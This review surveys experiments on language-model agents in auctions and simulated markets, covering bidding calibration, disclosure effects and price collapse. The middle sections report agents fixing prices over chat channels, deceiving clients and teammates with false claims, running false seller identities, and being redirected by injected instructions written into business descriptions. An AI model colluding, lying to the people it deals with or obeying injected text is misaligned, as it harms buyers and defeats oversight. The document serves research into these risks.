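GPT-5.2 missed almost all of the work because it was too cautious, although it was as good at the tasks as Gemini. With a $2 penalty and a limit that never exceeds $1, a model can't win a task unless it states at least a 67% chance of success, and GPT-5.2 usually stated less.

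Gemini, the most overconfident model, earned the most, so the simulation doesn't show that overconfidence loses money, although the arithmetic shows that it can. Having no rivals helped Gemini, because it could bid about $0.15 and still receive $0.58 on average. Even so, its profit is surprisingly high. By a rough calculation, it would have collected about $0.39 per task and paid about $0.33 in penalties, unless most of its failures were on tasks it didn't win.

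### Markets of competing models

Fradkin and Krishnan also had the six models compete for 50 of the tasks. Each model submitted a price and its estimated chance of success, and the operator used these and the expected cost to calculate a score. The model with the highest score got the task, and if it failed, a different model could make a second attempt. The table compares this market with two alternatives.

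| Arrangement | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Market, original run | 29 |
| Market, repeated run | 23 |
| Market in which each model saw its own past record | 28 |
| Central router | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 24 |

The two market runs used the same rules but their results differed by six tasks, as large a difference as any in the table, so the experiment is too small to rank the arrangements. The central router, a single model that assigned each task, did about as well as the market. This suggests that having a variety of models probably helped more than the bidding did.

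Fradkin and Krishnan attribute most of the drop in the repeated run to Gemini, which bid aggressively, won often and performed poorly. A simulation with one bidder can't reveal this damage, because an overconfident model has no competitors to take work from.

Access to testing tools mattered more than the bidding. In this market, a model had to submit its fix without testing it. When GPT-5.2 worked alone but could run tests and revise its work, it solved 37 of the same 50 tasks.

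Showing a model its own record is an easy way to improve its forecasts. In the 93-task test, it raised the average stated chance of success from 73% to 81%, close to the actual 79%. But the average profit in the simulated auctions barely changed, from 8.5 cents to 8.2. A model that solves 80% of its tasks and gives 80% as its chance every time is right on average, but its bids don't help a buyer find the 20% it will fail. For an auction to be worthwhile, a model's forecasts have to be higher for the tasks that suit it.

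Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the loss that wrong forecasts can cause under their scoring rule (value times chance of success, minus cost). Suppose a task is worth 100 and every agent's stated chance of success is within 10 percentage points of the truth. The winner's score can then be at most 10 too high and the best agent's at most 10 too low, so the loss from choosing the wrong agent is at most 20. With errors as large as those of Gemini and GPT-5.2, the loss could reach almost 30.

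In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the auction beat five centralised routers on all six sets of questions, though sometimes only narrowly. But the forecasts came from small programs the researchers had trained on records of each model's answers, not from the language models themselves. The corrected bids in Zhou and colleagues' Agora also rely on such records. Records of past results may be a better basis for bids than a model's self-assessment, at least for tasks that resemble earlier ones.

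### Prices in a simulated job market

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, let models choose their own prices. Eight language models and two simple programs competed for 100 rounds on AI-Work, a simulated freelance platform. Each round offered up to 16 jobs, with budgets of roughly $4 to $10. An agent could bid on up to five jobs and win up to three, or it could skip the bidding and train one of its skills. Apart from a little randomness, the platform ranked bidders by

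score = reputation^0.6 × (budget / bid)^0.4

GPT-OSS-120B's winning bids averaged 55% of the budget, while the other models' averages were between 73% and 87%. Under the scoring rule, asking for 55% instead of GPT-5's 74% makes up for a reputation that is 18% lower. GPT-OSS-120B won 93% of its bids and earned $727 on average over ten runs, while GPT-5 won 59% and earned $703. Earnings varied so much between runs that the $24 difference doesn't show which strategy was better.

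The work costs the agents in this market nothing, so any price above zero is a profit. Low bids are therefore a strategy and can't be a costly error. The agents also didn't do real tasks in these experiments. The platform simulated the quality of their work from a number representing each agent's skill. AI-Work can show how models respond to competition, but not whether they would bid below a real cost.

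Agents usually received their full bid however well they did the job, and bad work only hurt their reputation. Chiu and colleagues also tried multiplying the payment by the quality of the work. The average benefit to clients, on the platform's own measure, rose from 0.31 to 0.66, with gains in all ten versions of the market they tested. They attribute the gain to extra training, since better skills now directly increased an agent's pay. But late in the runs, training had increased in only four of the ten versions, so extra training probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

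Skill at bidding also affected who got the work. In another test, all the language-model agents ran on GPT-5, but some had instructions to assess their own abilities, study their rivals and plan ahead. These agents each took 14.3% of the market, compared with 9.7% for agents with only standard instructions to reason step by step. They didn't have better reputations, and they charged slightly more. Such an auction may therefore reward an owner for writing better bidding instructions, even if the agent's work is no better.

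A human freelancer can do only a limited amount of work at once, whereas an owner can run many copies of an agent. In simulations with agents that acted at random, Chiu and colleagues raised the number of jobs one agent could take per round from one to eight. Work became more concentrated, especially when there were few types of job. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents earn the same and close to 1 when one agent earns nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.70 with a single type of job but 0.24 with 64 types, because agents could then build separate reputations in different fields.

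Language models showed a similar but weaker pattern. Among 64 agents, increasing the number of job types from four to 16 lowered the coefficient from 0.66 to 0.57. This can happen without any agent cheating, and it may leave a buyer with few serious bidders. Gemp and colleagues' translation market collapsed when agents had only one potential buyer, and a buyer who depends on one dominant agent would be in a similarly weak position.

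### Agents that hire each other

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes a market in which language models both bid for work and do it. The market had 25 agents, five from each of five model families, and a pool of 234 tasks such as editing documents, querying data and writing code. Each agent specialised in one of five skills. It had to hire others for its own tasks and could bid for theirs. Bids were sealed and contained a price and a short proposal. The buyer chose a winner and later inspected the work. It had to pay at least half of the winning bid and could decide whether to pay the rest. Liu and colleagues ran the market for 24 rounds and repeated it ten times.

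Liu and colleagues compared this with agents that did all their own tasks. The surplus per completed task (the quality-adjusted value of the work minus the computing cost) was 1.58 times as high in the market. Specialisation is a likely reason, since a coding agent no longer had to edit documents. The surplus depends on the rewards, which they set at about five times what a standard model would normally spend on the task, and higher for difficult tasks.

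The market also had substantial overhead, because bidding, choosing a contractor and judging the result all took computing time. This overhead was too large to justify contracts for single tasks, so each contract covered ten similar ones. An auction for short requests could easily use more computing time than it saves.

Buyers paid less than 95% of the winning bid for 14% of the adequate work, meaning work that scored at least 0.5 out of 1 on the benchmark's own test. If buyers paid half the bid in these cases and the full bid in all others, contractors who always did adequate work would receive 93% of their bids on average. An agent with a cost of 30 would then have to bid about 32.3 to break even.

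A good part of the underpayment was probably error, though some could have been strategic, since underpaying saves the buyer money. The buyers didn't know the test scores, and they were poor judges of mediocre work. Among tasks with scores between 0 and 0.5, payment correlated only weakly with quality (0.16, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Instructing the agents to be honest or collaborative also didn't consistently reduce the disputes, which it should have done if most of the underpayment had been deliberate. An independent evaluator could remove the buyer's incentive to underpay, but it might misjudge mediocre work too.

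Agents with a record of paying in full tended to end up richer. Contractors may have preferred them, or richer agents may just have been able to afford to pay more. The market normally replaced its poorest agent with a copy of the richest every six rounds. When Liu and colleagues increased the competition by replacing three agents every three rounds, both the quality of the work and the agents' wealth fell.

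Diagon also raises a task's reward if the task attracts no bids or the buyer rejects them all, and keeps raising it until somebody takes the task. This helps when the reward was too low to cover the cost, but it could invite manipulation. If only one agent can do a task, at a cost of 30, and the reward starts at 50, that agent could wait until the reward reached 90 and then ask for 85. Several capable agents could do the same if each trusted the others to wait. The buyer has a similar incentive to reject reasonable bids, because it collects the larger reward when the work is done.

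This is an inference from the rule, and Liu and colleagues don't report that any agent behaved this way. It would be hard to prove, since an agent waiting for a better price looks the same as one that considers the task unprofitable. A cap on the reward would limit the gain from waiting, but some expensive tasks might then go undone.

### What bidders can see

Some of the largest effects in these experiments came from changing the information agents had about each other. In AI-Work, agents normally saw who had won each job but not the price. When Chiu and colleagues revealed past winning prices, winning bids late in the runs averaged 61% of the budget instead of 71%, and they were lower in all ten versions of the market. An agent that has just lost a job with a $10 budget to a $7 bid can bid $6.90 next time. Banchio and Skrzypacz's learning programs also competed harder when they were given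 the bid they had to beat. Lower prices are good for buyers as long as they still cover the cost of the work, but AI-Work can't test whether they do.

In Diagon, Liu and colleagues told the agents which model family each trading partner belonged to. Trade between families collapsed, and neither the quality of work nor the agents' wealth improved overall. The agents may have trusted their own family more or judged its work more favourably. Either way, a buyer that deals only with its own family has at most four possible contractors instead of 24. Platforms may want to disclose the model behind each agent for accountability, but this result suggests that disclosure can reduce competition even if no agent intends to exclude anyone.

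*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested the disclosure of costs and values with ten models, including some of the most recent. In each of 30 markets, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price without seeing the others'. The market matched the highest bid with the lowest offer, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's offer. In one condition, the agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they also knew every exact value and cost.

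The table shows how much of the possible gain from trade the agents achieved when all six were copies of the same model.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Suppose an hour of computing time costs a seller 30 and is worth 70 to a buyer. If they know only the rankings, the seller might ask for 40 and the buyer offer 60, so they trade at 50. If the seller knows the buyer could pay 70 and the buyer knows the seller's cost, the seller may ask for 62 and the buyer may offer only 38, so they don't trade and lose the gain of 40 they could have shared.

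The agents could tell which trades were worthwhile. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 submitted prices that paired buyers and sellers almost perfectly, and those pairs would have achieved more than 99% of the possible gain if they had traded. No agent lied or broke a rule. The failure was partly strategic, because Erdogan and colleagues had instructed every agent to maximise its own gain, and partly an error, because each side misjudged how much the other would demand.

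When the possible gain was small, several models completed more trades with exact information, perhaps because they could see that there was little room to push for a better price. When the gain was large, nine of the ten models completed fewer trades with exact information, and the tenth completed the same number. Markets that mixed two different models also did worse on average with full disclosure, by 5 to 15 percentage points. But the agents had only one chance to name a price, and some of the failed trades might have gone through if they could have tried again.

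Full disclosure was more useful in a separate test, in which two agents negotiated which goods to exchange. With two kinds of goods, some models did better with exact values and others with rankings. With ten kinds, nine of the ten models did better with exact values, because good exchanges were harder to find. A job with many parts and several possible contractors may be more like this test than like the sale of an hour of computing time.

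Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the exact values to a mediator, which proposed an exchange that the two agents could accept or reject. Mediation came close to the best possible result in markets where direct negotiation had worked better with rankings. A task platform could similarly collect each bidder's detailed costs and keep them from the other bidders, but the bidders would have to trust the platform not to use their costs against them.

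## Experiments on collusion, deception and false identities among language models

Few of the bad bids in those experiments broke a rule. Other researchers have looked for conduct that a platform would normally forbid, such as price-fixing, false claims and false identities. The meaning of their results depends on the agents' instructions. If researchers tell an agent to cheat, the experiment shows only that it can and how much damage it does. If they permit cheating, the experiment shows whether the agent will cheat when nobody objects. If the instructions mention only profit and the agent still cheats, owners could end up with cheating agents without intending to.

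### Price-fixing with a chat channel

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with five buyers and five sellers, all language models. Each lot of metal cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest offers and set each price halfway between the two. The agents' instructions were to maximise their company's profit and didn't mention collusion. In some sessions, the sellers could send each other one message per round.

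Sellers that could send messages used them to discuss prices, and their offers became more alike. Agrawal and colleagues also tested two kinds of outside pressure. In one, an overseer read the messages, and the instructions warned sellers that they would lose their licence for colluding. In the other, the chief executive wrote that management was tracking the average price of each agent's trades and would decommission agents with poor margins.

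| Condition (GPT-4.1 sellers) | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Prices were higher with messages than without, but the sellers earned less, though with ten sessions per condition the margins of error overlap for both prices and earnings. A rough calculation suggests that the sellers earned less because they made fewer sales. At a profit of $10.52 per lot, $451 corresponds to about 43 sales out of a possible 150, compared with about 79 without messages. The sellers held out for more and the buyers often refused. Each trade creates $20 of value, so the 36 missing trades cost the market about $720, while the higher price took only about $120 from the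 buyers.

Price-fixing was much less profitable with these buyers because they could wait for a better offer, unlike a buyer that accepts any price up to a fixed ceiling.

After the overseer caught the sellers colluding, it limited their messages to five characters. Some sellers then sent a single symbol, such as a downward arrow, apparently to suggest a price change. But overall, the sellers coordinated less and prices fell. When the chief executive pressured the sellers, prices stayed above $96 with or without the overseer. This may not have been collusion, because the chief executive's message rewarded a high average price, which gave even a seller acting alone a reason to refuse cheap trades.

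In a separate comparison of models, GPT-4.1 sellers got an average of $91.44, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers compromised more readily and got $88.63. Groups that mixed the two got $89.37.

In Agrawal and colleagues' market of five identical buyers and five identical sellers, every price from $80 to $100 balances supply and demand. Competition could therefore produce prices as high as $100, although Agrawal and colleagues treat any price above $90 as higher than competition would produce. The sellers' messages are therefore better evidence of collusion than their prices.

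A forum post, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, describes a similar experiment with 13 models. Three buyers and three sellers submitted sealed bids over eight rounds and could use an optional chat channel. The instructions set profit maximisation as the goal and did not hint at coordination. But they described the agent as purely an execution program and said that another system handled risk checks, which may have suggested that legality was someone else's responsibility.

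Every model used the channel to fix prices in some games. Sellers proposed minimum prices and sometimes agreed to take turns winning. OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the players, read the logs and scored each agent's conduct for illegality out of 10. Grok 4 scored 7 or more in 75% of its games, DeepSeek R1 in 71%, o3 in 51%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 32% and Grok 3 Beta in 19%. These scores show how often the models tried to fix prices, but the post doesn't compare prices with and without the channel. In Agrawal and colleagues' market, such attempts did not increase the sellers' profits.

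When sellers couldn't message each other, some made deals with buyers instead. In one game, Claude Opus 4 agreed to ask for 40 while a buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at the midpoint, 52. They could both have named 52, but another seller asking for 45 might then have been matched first. Moving their prices apart by equal amounts put them at the front of the queue without changing the price of the trade. Under a first-price rule, the seller would have received only the 40 it asked for.

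### Collusion without messages

Agents may also keep prices high just by watching each other. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes the best-known early test, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, in which GPT-4 agents told to maximise long-run profit set prices for competing products over 300 periods. They soon charged more than the competitive price without communicating, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more.

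*Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* studies a format closer to a task auction. The bidders decide when to accept a payout posted by a platform, and they can't communicate. The theory of repeated games gives a simple condition for when such bidders can collude. Suppose n agents can each do a task for 30, and the payout rises towards 100 until someone accepts. If all of them wait for 100 and a draw picks the winner, each earns 70/n per auction on average. An agent that accepts just before the others earns almost 70 at once, but the others then stop waiting and future profits disappear. If δ is the chance that there will be another auction, waiting is worthwhile when

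(70/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ 70, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two agents can collude if the chance of another auction is at least 50%. This threshold rises to 80% for five agents and 90% for ten. The experiments followed the same pattern, with prices above the competitive level in small auctions and returning to it as the number of bidders grew.

In the formula, δ can also stand for patience, or how much an agent values future profits. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of patient agents kept prices high, while pairs that differed in patience colluded less. This fits the theory, because an impatient agent has more reason to take the immediate profit. Differences in model size didn't prevent collusion and sometimes helped it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also found that mixing models doesn't reliably disrupt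 collusion, so a platform with agents from many vendors isn't necessarily safe from it.

Unlike the Q-learning bidders in earlier simulations, language models can respond to a simple written instruction to avoid collusion, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found. But instructions can also make collusion worse. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) refined agents' instructions to increase profit. Agents with the original instructions colluded only loosely, and their prices fluctuated. The refined instructions told agents to keep stable price differences and avoid ties, and they also kept prices high in similar markets that were new to the agents. An owner who tried many sets of instructions and kept the most profitable could therefore end up with a colluding agent without asking for one.

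*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) objects that high prices alone don't prove collusion, because collusion depends on how agents would react if one of them cut its price. Agents' prices can rise and fall together even if each agent is only maximising its current profit. Their written reasoning isn't reliable proof either. A more direct test would be for researchers to lower one agent's price and see whether the others punish it.

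### Measuring harm to a shared goal

Agents that are supposed to work as a team can also collude. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that discuss how to divide up work and then act. In one test, each agent claims a software task or skips its turn. The team scores points for completing tasks, especially urgent ones, and loses points for high costs and duplicated work. There are no bids or payments, so the tests resemble a system such as Agora more than a market between owners.

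Nakamura and colleagues measure harm by *regret*, the difference between the best possible score and the actual score. For example, suppose agents A, B and C can each take one of four tasks. If two agents take the same task, neither scores any points for it. The table shows how many points each agent would earn for the team.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
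| B | 4 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 10 | 2 |

The best division gives task 1 to A, task 2 to B and task 3 to C, for 22 points. Suppose A and B privately agree to raise their joint score. A takes task 3, B takes task 2, and they falsely tell C that someone has reserved task 1, so C takes task 4. The team scores 8 + 7 + 2 = 17, so its overall regret is 5.

The second measure shows who bears the loss. Each agent's own regret is the best score it could have achieved, given what the others did, minus its actual score. A and B could not have done better, so their regret is 0. C could have taken task 1 for 6 points but got 2, so its regret is 4. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it, which here is 4.

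The coalition advantage can miss some of the harm. If C had ignored the lie and taken task 1, it would have been zero, even though A had still taken the task that C should have done. The team would have scored 21, for an overall regret of 1. Both measures also require knowing the value of every possible choice, and the coalition advantage requires a list of the suspected members. An auctioneer whose bidders have private costs usually lacks this information.

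In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models. They gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, either with no other change or with an instruction to maximise their joint reward. The coalition advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models with the instruction and in 11 without it, which is not much more than the half expected by chance. The average increase without the instruction was 0.31, with a margin of error from −0.52 to 1.19, so the private channel alone had no reliable effect.

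The private channel did affect what the agents said. A language model that rated conversations for collusion from 0 to 5 gave scores that were 0.51 higher on average, a statistically reliable increase. But in one example of "unprompted collusion", an agent tells its partner which task it wants and suggests that they avoid duplicating work, as good teammates also do. A private channel gives two agents more room to communicate as well as more secrecy, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

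In a follow-up with 50 pairs of runs, one model, GPT-4.1-mini, did gain a larger coalition advantage without any instruction to collude. Nakamura and colleagues call this result exploratory because they chose the model after it had already shown a large effect.

When agents in a simulated hospital were told to collude, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually achieved their aims, while those made up only of departments often failed. A platform may therefore need to watch a few powerful agents more closely than the rest.

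Nakamura and colleagues also tested two remedies. In the software test, when agents were told to maximise their joint reward, a monitoring model read the private messages and reported any coalition plans to the whole team. This reduced the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. In a scheduling test, some agents spread a false claim that a colleague was unavailable. Other agents believed the claim in 8 of 40 cases, but in none of 40 when they could see a reliable record of the colleague's availability.

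### False claims by bidders

*Do Language Models Deceive?*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, tested several leading models in art auctions. The models deceived others in 44% of competitive interactions without explicit instructions to do so. The models themselves labelled their tactics with terms such as false disinterest and strategic misdirection, and their private reasoning differed from what they said in public.

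The 44% figure therefore depends partly on how the models described their own conduct. It also includes tactics that differ greatly in seriousness. Most people would regard feigning disinterest in a painting as ordinary bargaining, whereas a contractor that invents a qualification is committing fraud. Neither feigned disinterest nor a decoy bid would achieve anything in a sealed auction with one round.

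In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied lies that matter more to a buyer of work. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents whose only goal was to win competed for a client's job. Each agent had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and schedule. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the agents wrote.

Ying and colleagues permitted deception in one version of their experiment and didn't mention it in the other. Permission made little difference when agents submitted a single proposal. GPT-4o also checked the proposals against the profiles and found at least one false claim in 90% to 98% of sessions with permission and 84% to 94% of those without it.

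The agents could then review a session and revise their strategy. The table shows results for the version that didn't mention deception.

| Model | Contracts won before | Contracts won after | False claims per session before | False claims per session after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 3.46 | 3.92 |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 3.62 | 3.74 |
| Grok 4 | 10% | 40% | 3.26 | 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 3.06 | 3.54 |
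| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 3.54 | 3.78 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 3.02 | 3.42 |

The agents' abilities hadn't changed, so a client that relied on their proposals was more likely to hire an agent it had previously rejected for the same job. Ying and colleagues conclude that competition drives agents towards deception. But the agents won at least four times as many contracts after increasing their false claims by only 3% to 16%. They had also seen their rival's bid and could have learned what appealed to the client. Most of the additional wins may have come from more persuasive proposals, including more convincing lies, rather than from more lying.

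Ying and colleagues also guided some agents towards honesty, and Gemini then won every contract. But by the study's count, Gemini and Kimi still made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without this guidance. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a truthful bidder would do. Either the guidance failed to make the agents honest or GPT-4o counted some ordinary sales talk as deception.

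This agrees with Porter and colleagues' argument that agents will exaggerate if failure carries no penalty. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, the winner didn't even have to do the job, so the results are little evidence of how the same models would bid if they were fined for failing.

Agents can deceive each other even when they have no conflict of interest. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation, with no mention of deception in the instructions. They classified 28.65% of messages as deceptive when all the agents had the same goal, compared with 21.65% when the agents were competing. A company that runs an internal auction might therefore need to check what its agents report, even if they gain nothing by winning.

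### One seller with many identities

The theorem about false names in VCG auctions concerns an agent that splits its bid to raise its payment. When buyers can't judge quality before they pay, a dishonest seller can also use false names to fill more of the list they see, and can abandon any name that gets a bad reputation.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tests deception through false identities in a simulation called the Lemon Market. Twelve seller identities offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest seller controls three, six or nine of the identities. All its cars are poor quality, but it advertises them as better and writes in a different style for each identity. The researchers built this deception into the seller, so the experiment tests how well buyers defend themselves, not whether models choose to cheat.

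A poor car is worth $5,000 to a buyer, so a buyer that pays $30,000 for it loses $25,000. Each round, buyers see up to five randomly chosen listings with each seller's reputation, and can buy at most one car. After a purchase, they can vote the seller up or down. Reputation is the share of upvotes among the last ten votes. When an identity's reputation falls below 0.3, the dishonest seller replaces that identity with a new one, whose reputation starts at 0.8.

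With three identities, the dishonest seller received less than 5% of all revenue. With nine, it received between 10% and 17%, depending on which model the buyers used. Buyers using Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 bought more of its cars than those using Gemini 3 Flash.

These shares are far below the 75% of identities that the seller controlled, so the buyers avoided most of the fraud. But the number of bids per round also fell, from about ten with three false identities to six with nine. Part of the reason may be that buyers more often saw no honest seller. If each identity has one listing and nine of the twelve are false, a buyer that sees five listings will see no honest seller in 126 of 792 selections, or about 16% of the time. With six false identities, the chance is under 1%. Honest sellers therefore lose business even when buyers recognise the fraud.

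Reputation scores could help buyers spot the false identities, whose scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 while honest sellers' stayed close to 1. But buyers didn't use this difference consistently. New identities started with a score well above that of a typical false identity, which made it attractive to replace false identities with new ones. A lower starting score would make this less attractive, but it would also make it harder for honest newcomers to find buyers.

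Karten and colleagues then gave buyers more sceptical instructions. They listed typical prices for each level of quality, warned that some sellers misrepresent their cars, and told buyers to consider the seller's reputation and their own past purchases. With six false identities and Gemini buyers, the new instructions reduced the dishonest seller's share of revenue by about 30%. Buyers, who had been losing heavily, almost broke even, and the number of trades stayed about the same. The researchers ran each setting only three times, so these figures are approximate.

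Training a small buyer model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to recognise the dishonest seller's listings raised its detection rate from 88% to 92%. The improvement was small, but the number of false identities rose from three to about seven during training. The trained buyer was also cautious with honest sellers, with purchase rates for their cars between 17% and 33% during training.

This type of fraud is less useful in an auction that chooses winners on price alone and pays only for successful work, because a new reputation has no effect on who wins. But many proposed platforms choose partly on reputation, so bidders benefit if they can easily replace an identity. Requiring deposits or proof of identity would make this harder.

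### Persuasive text and first offers

An attacker can also target the model that reads the bids. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which assistant agents chose restaurants or building contractors for customers. The researchers wrote manipulative text into some business descriptions. They told the assistants to find their customers the best deal, so any bad choice was a failure to resist manipulation, not misconduct.

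Some descriptions used invented awards, fake reviews or frightening claims about competitors. Others contained an injected instruction, text disguised as a command from the system that told the assistant to choose a particular business. The strongest models tested, all from 2025, resisted most of these attacks, though Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat vulnerable to the most forceful injected instructions. Older and smaller models, such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B, did much worse, and injected instructions often redirected all their payments to the attacker. Newer models may respond differently.

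In these tests, the text came from a business that wanted the sale. An outsider who could edit a task description or a public review might use the same methods against every agent that read it. A second-price rule doesn't protect against this, because it can't correct a buyer's false belief about which bidder does good work.

*Magentic Marketplace* also reports that all the models strongly preferred the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. A business could therefore gain more by replying quickly than by lowering its price. Longer lists of search results led to worse purchases, possibly because assistants contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them.

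Auction theory assumes that the auctioneer compares all the bids, so an assistant that accepts the first offer isn't really holding an auction. A platform could prevent this by collecting sealed bids until a deadline and choosing the winner by a fixed formula, as long as price and past results are enough to rank the bidders. If a language model has to judge written proposals, showing them all at once might help. When Bansal and colleagues presented identical businesses in a list of search results, the strongest models chose each position about equally often, while Qwen3-4B picked the third more than half the time.

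## Experiments on price collapse among language models

The sellers in the price-fixing experiments tried to keep prices up, but in two experiments from 2026, prices collapsed. In one, firms undercut each other until most were bankrupt. In the other, hundreds of trading agents sold the same stock within a few minutes.

### Undercutting in The Crash

Karten and colleagues studied undercutting in The Crash, the other simulation in Agent Bazaar. Five firms, all run by the same language model, sell one good for 365 simulated days. Each firm starts with $500. Every day it sees some of its rivals' previous prices, sets its own price and buys stock at $1 a unit. It also pays $2 in overheads and a 5% tax on its cash. About 30 customers arrive each day, and each one compares a few randomly chosen firms and buys from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of cash leaves the market for good.

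Suppose all five firms charge $1.50. Each gets six customers a day and earns $1 after overheads. One firm then cuts its price to $1.49. The table shows the daily results before tax, assuming that firm has enough stock.

| Firms each customer compares | Customers of the cheaper firm | Its profit | Customers of each rival | Each rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | $0.94 | 6 | $1.00 |
| 3 | 18 | $6.82 | 3 | −$0.50 |
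| 5 | 30 | $12.70 | 0 | −$2.00 |

A price cut gains a firm nothing if customers see only one firm, but if they compare three, it is very profitable and pushes the other four firms into loss, so they have to cut their prices too. With customers split evenly, a firm needs to charge about $1.33 to cover its overheads, but prices can fall further. In some of Karten and colleagues' simulations, firms charged less than the $1 they had paid for their stock. One likely reason is that selling stock a firm already owns brings in cash at any price.

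In the baseline, customers compared three firms and no firm had instructions to hold its price.

| Model | Firms that went bankrupt | Final average price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |

Karten and colleagues ran each setting only three times, so these percentages describe 15 firms per model, of which 13, 10 and none, respectively, went bankrupt. Once most firms had gone bankrupt, the survivors raised their prices to more than three times what the good cost them.

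The Sonnet firms settled on a price of $1.94, which kept them all in business but with little cash to spare. If customers split evenly at that price, the tax would hold each firm's cash at about $73. But when customers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even when all five were told to hold their prices.

The Crash only loosely resembles the 2010 flash crash, although Karten and colleagues call it an analogue. Prices in The Crash rose again because competitors had gone bankrupt, whereas prices in 2010 recovered because buyers returned.

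### Instructions and training to hold prices

The price-holding instructions were never to sell below full cost, not to follow rivals' price cuts, and to buy only as much stock as the firm expected to sell. The firm also reviewed its own best days and the market's.

These instructions worked when customers compared few firms. When each customer saw one firm and three of the five firms had the instructions, between 13% and 20% of firms went bankrupt for all three models. When each customer saw three firms, Gemini's bankruptcy rate fell to 7%, but only if all five firms had the instructions. If only three had them, more than 80% of Gemini and GPT-5.4 firms went bankrupt. That rate is higher than the baseline for GPT-5.4, but three runs are too few to tell whether the instructions caused the increase.

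The market's rules may explain why holding the price can fail, even though it protects a firm from selling at a loss. When customers compare all five firms, a firm that charges one cent more than the cheapest sells nothing as long as the cheapest has stock. It still pays overheads and tax, so its $500 lasts only about 50 days even if it buys no more stock.

Karten and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to keep the market stable. During training, the share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87%, and the price settled near $2. The survival rate of firms that ran on the untrained model and competed normally also rose, from 0% to 68%, because the trained firms no longer joined in cutting prices. But these training markets lasted 32 days instead of 365, and the competitors never adapted to the trained firms.

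A successful cartel might also want a stable price of twice the unit cost. The trained firms kept each other in business at their customers' expense.

Whether language models undercut each other can depend on how their owners set them up. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market where two sellers offer an identical good and the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Agents that set a new price every period, after reading the full history of both sellers' prices, could keep prices well above cost when they competed with each other. Agents that revised their pricing plans only every 25 periods, from a summary of past results, moved towards the competitive price.

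The number of sellers also affected how long prices took to settle. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prices settled by period 196 with three sellers and by period 531 with four. With five sellers, the same number as in The Crash, prices hadn't settled after 1,000 periods, and the agents began to write in their reasoning about the fear of being undercut.

### Correlated selling in FARSIGHT

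Undercutting takes many rounds, because each firm reacts to the others' latest prices. Trading agents can cause a crash much faster if they all react to the same event. Wang and Saxena (2026) measured this in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* as part of FARSIGHT, a framework for rating the safety of trading agents.

Three language models were first asked what they would do with 300 shares in various situations. In half of the situations, the model saw an unsourced headline that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in all of these cases, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77%. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares.

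Without the headline, the models differed. Luna didn't trade at all. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen by 6% and its shares were already worth less than it had paid. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if it was already losing money.

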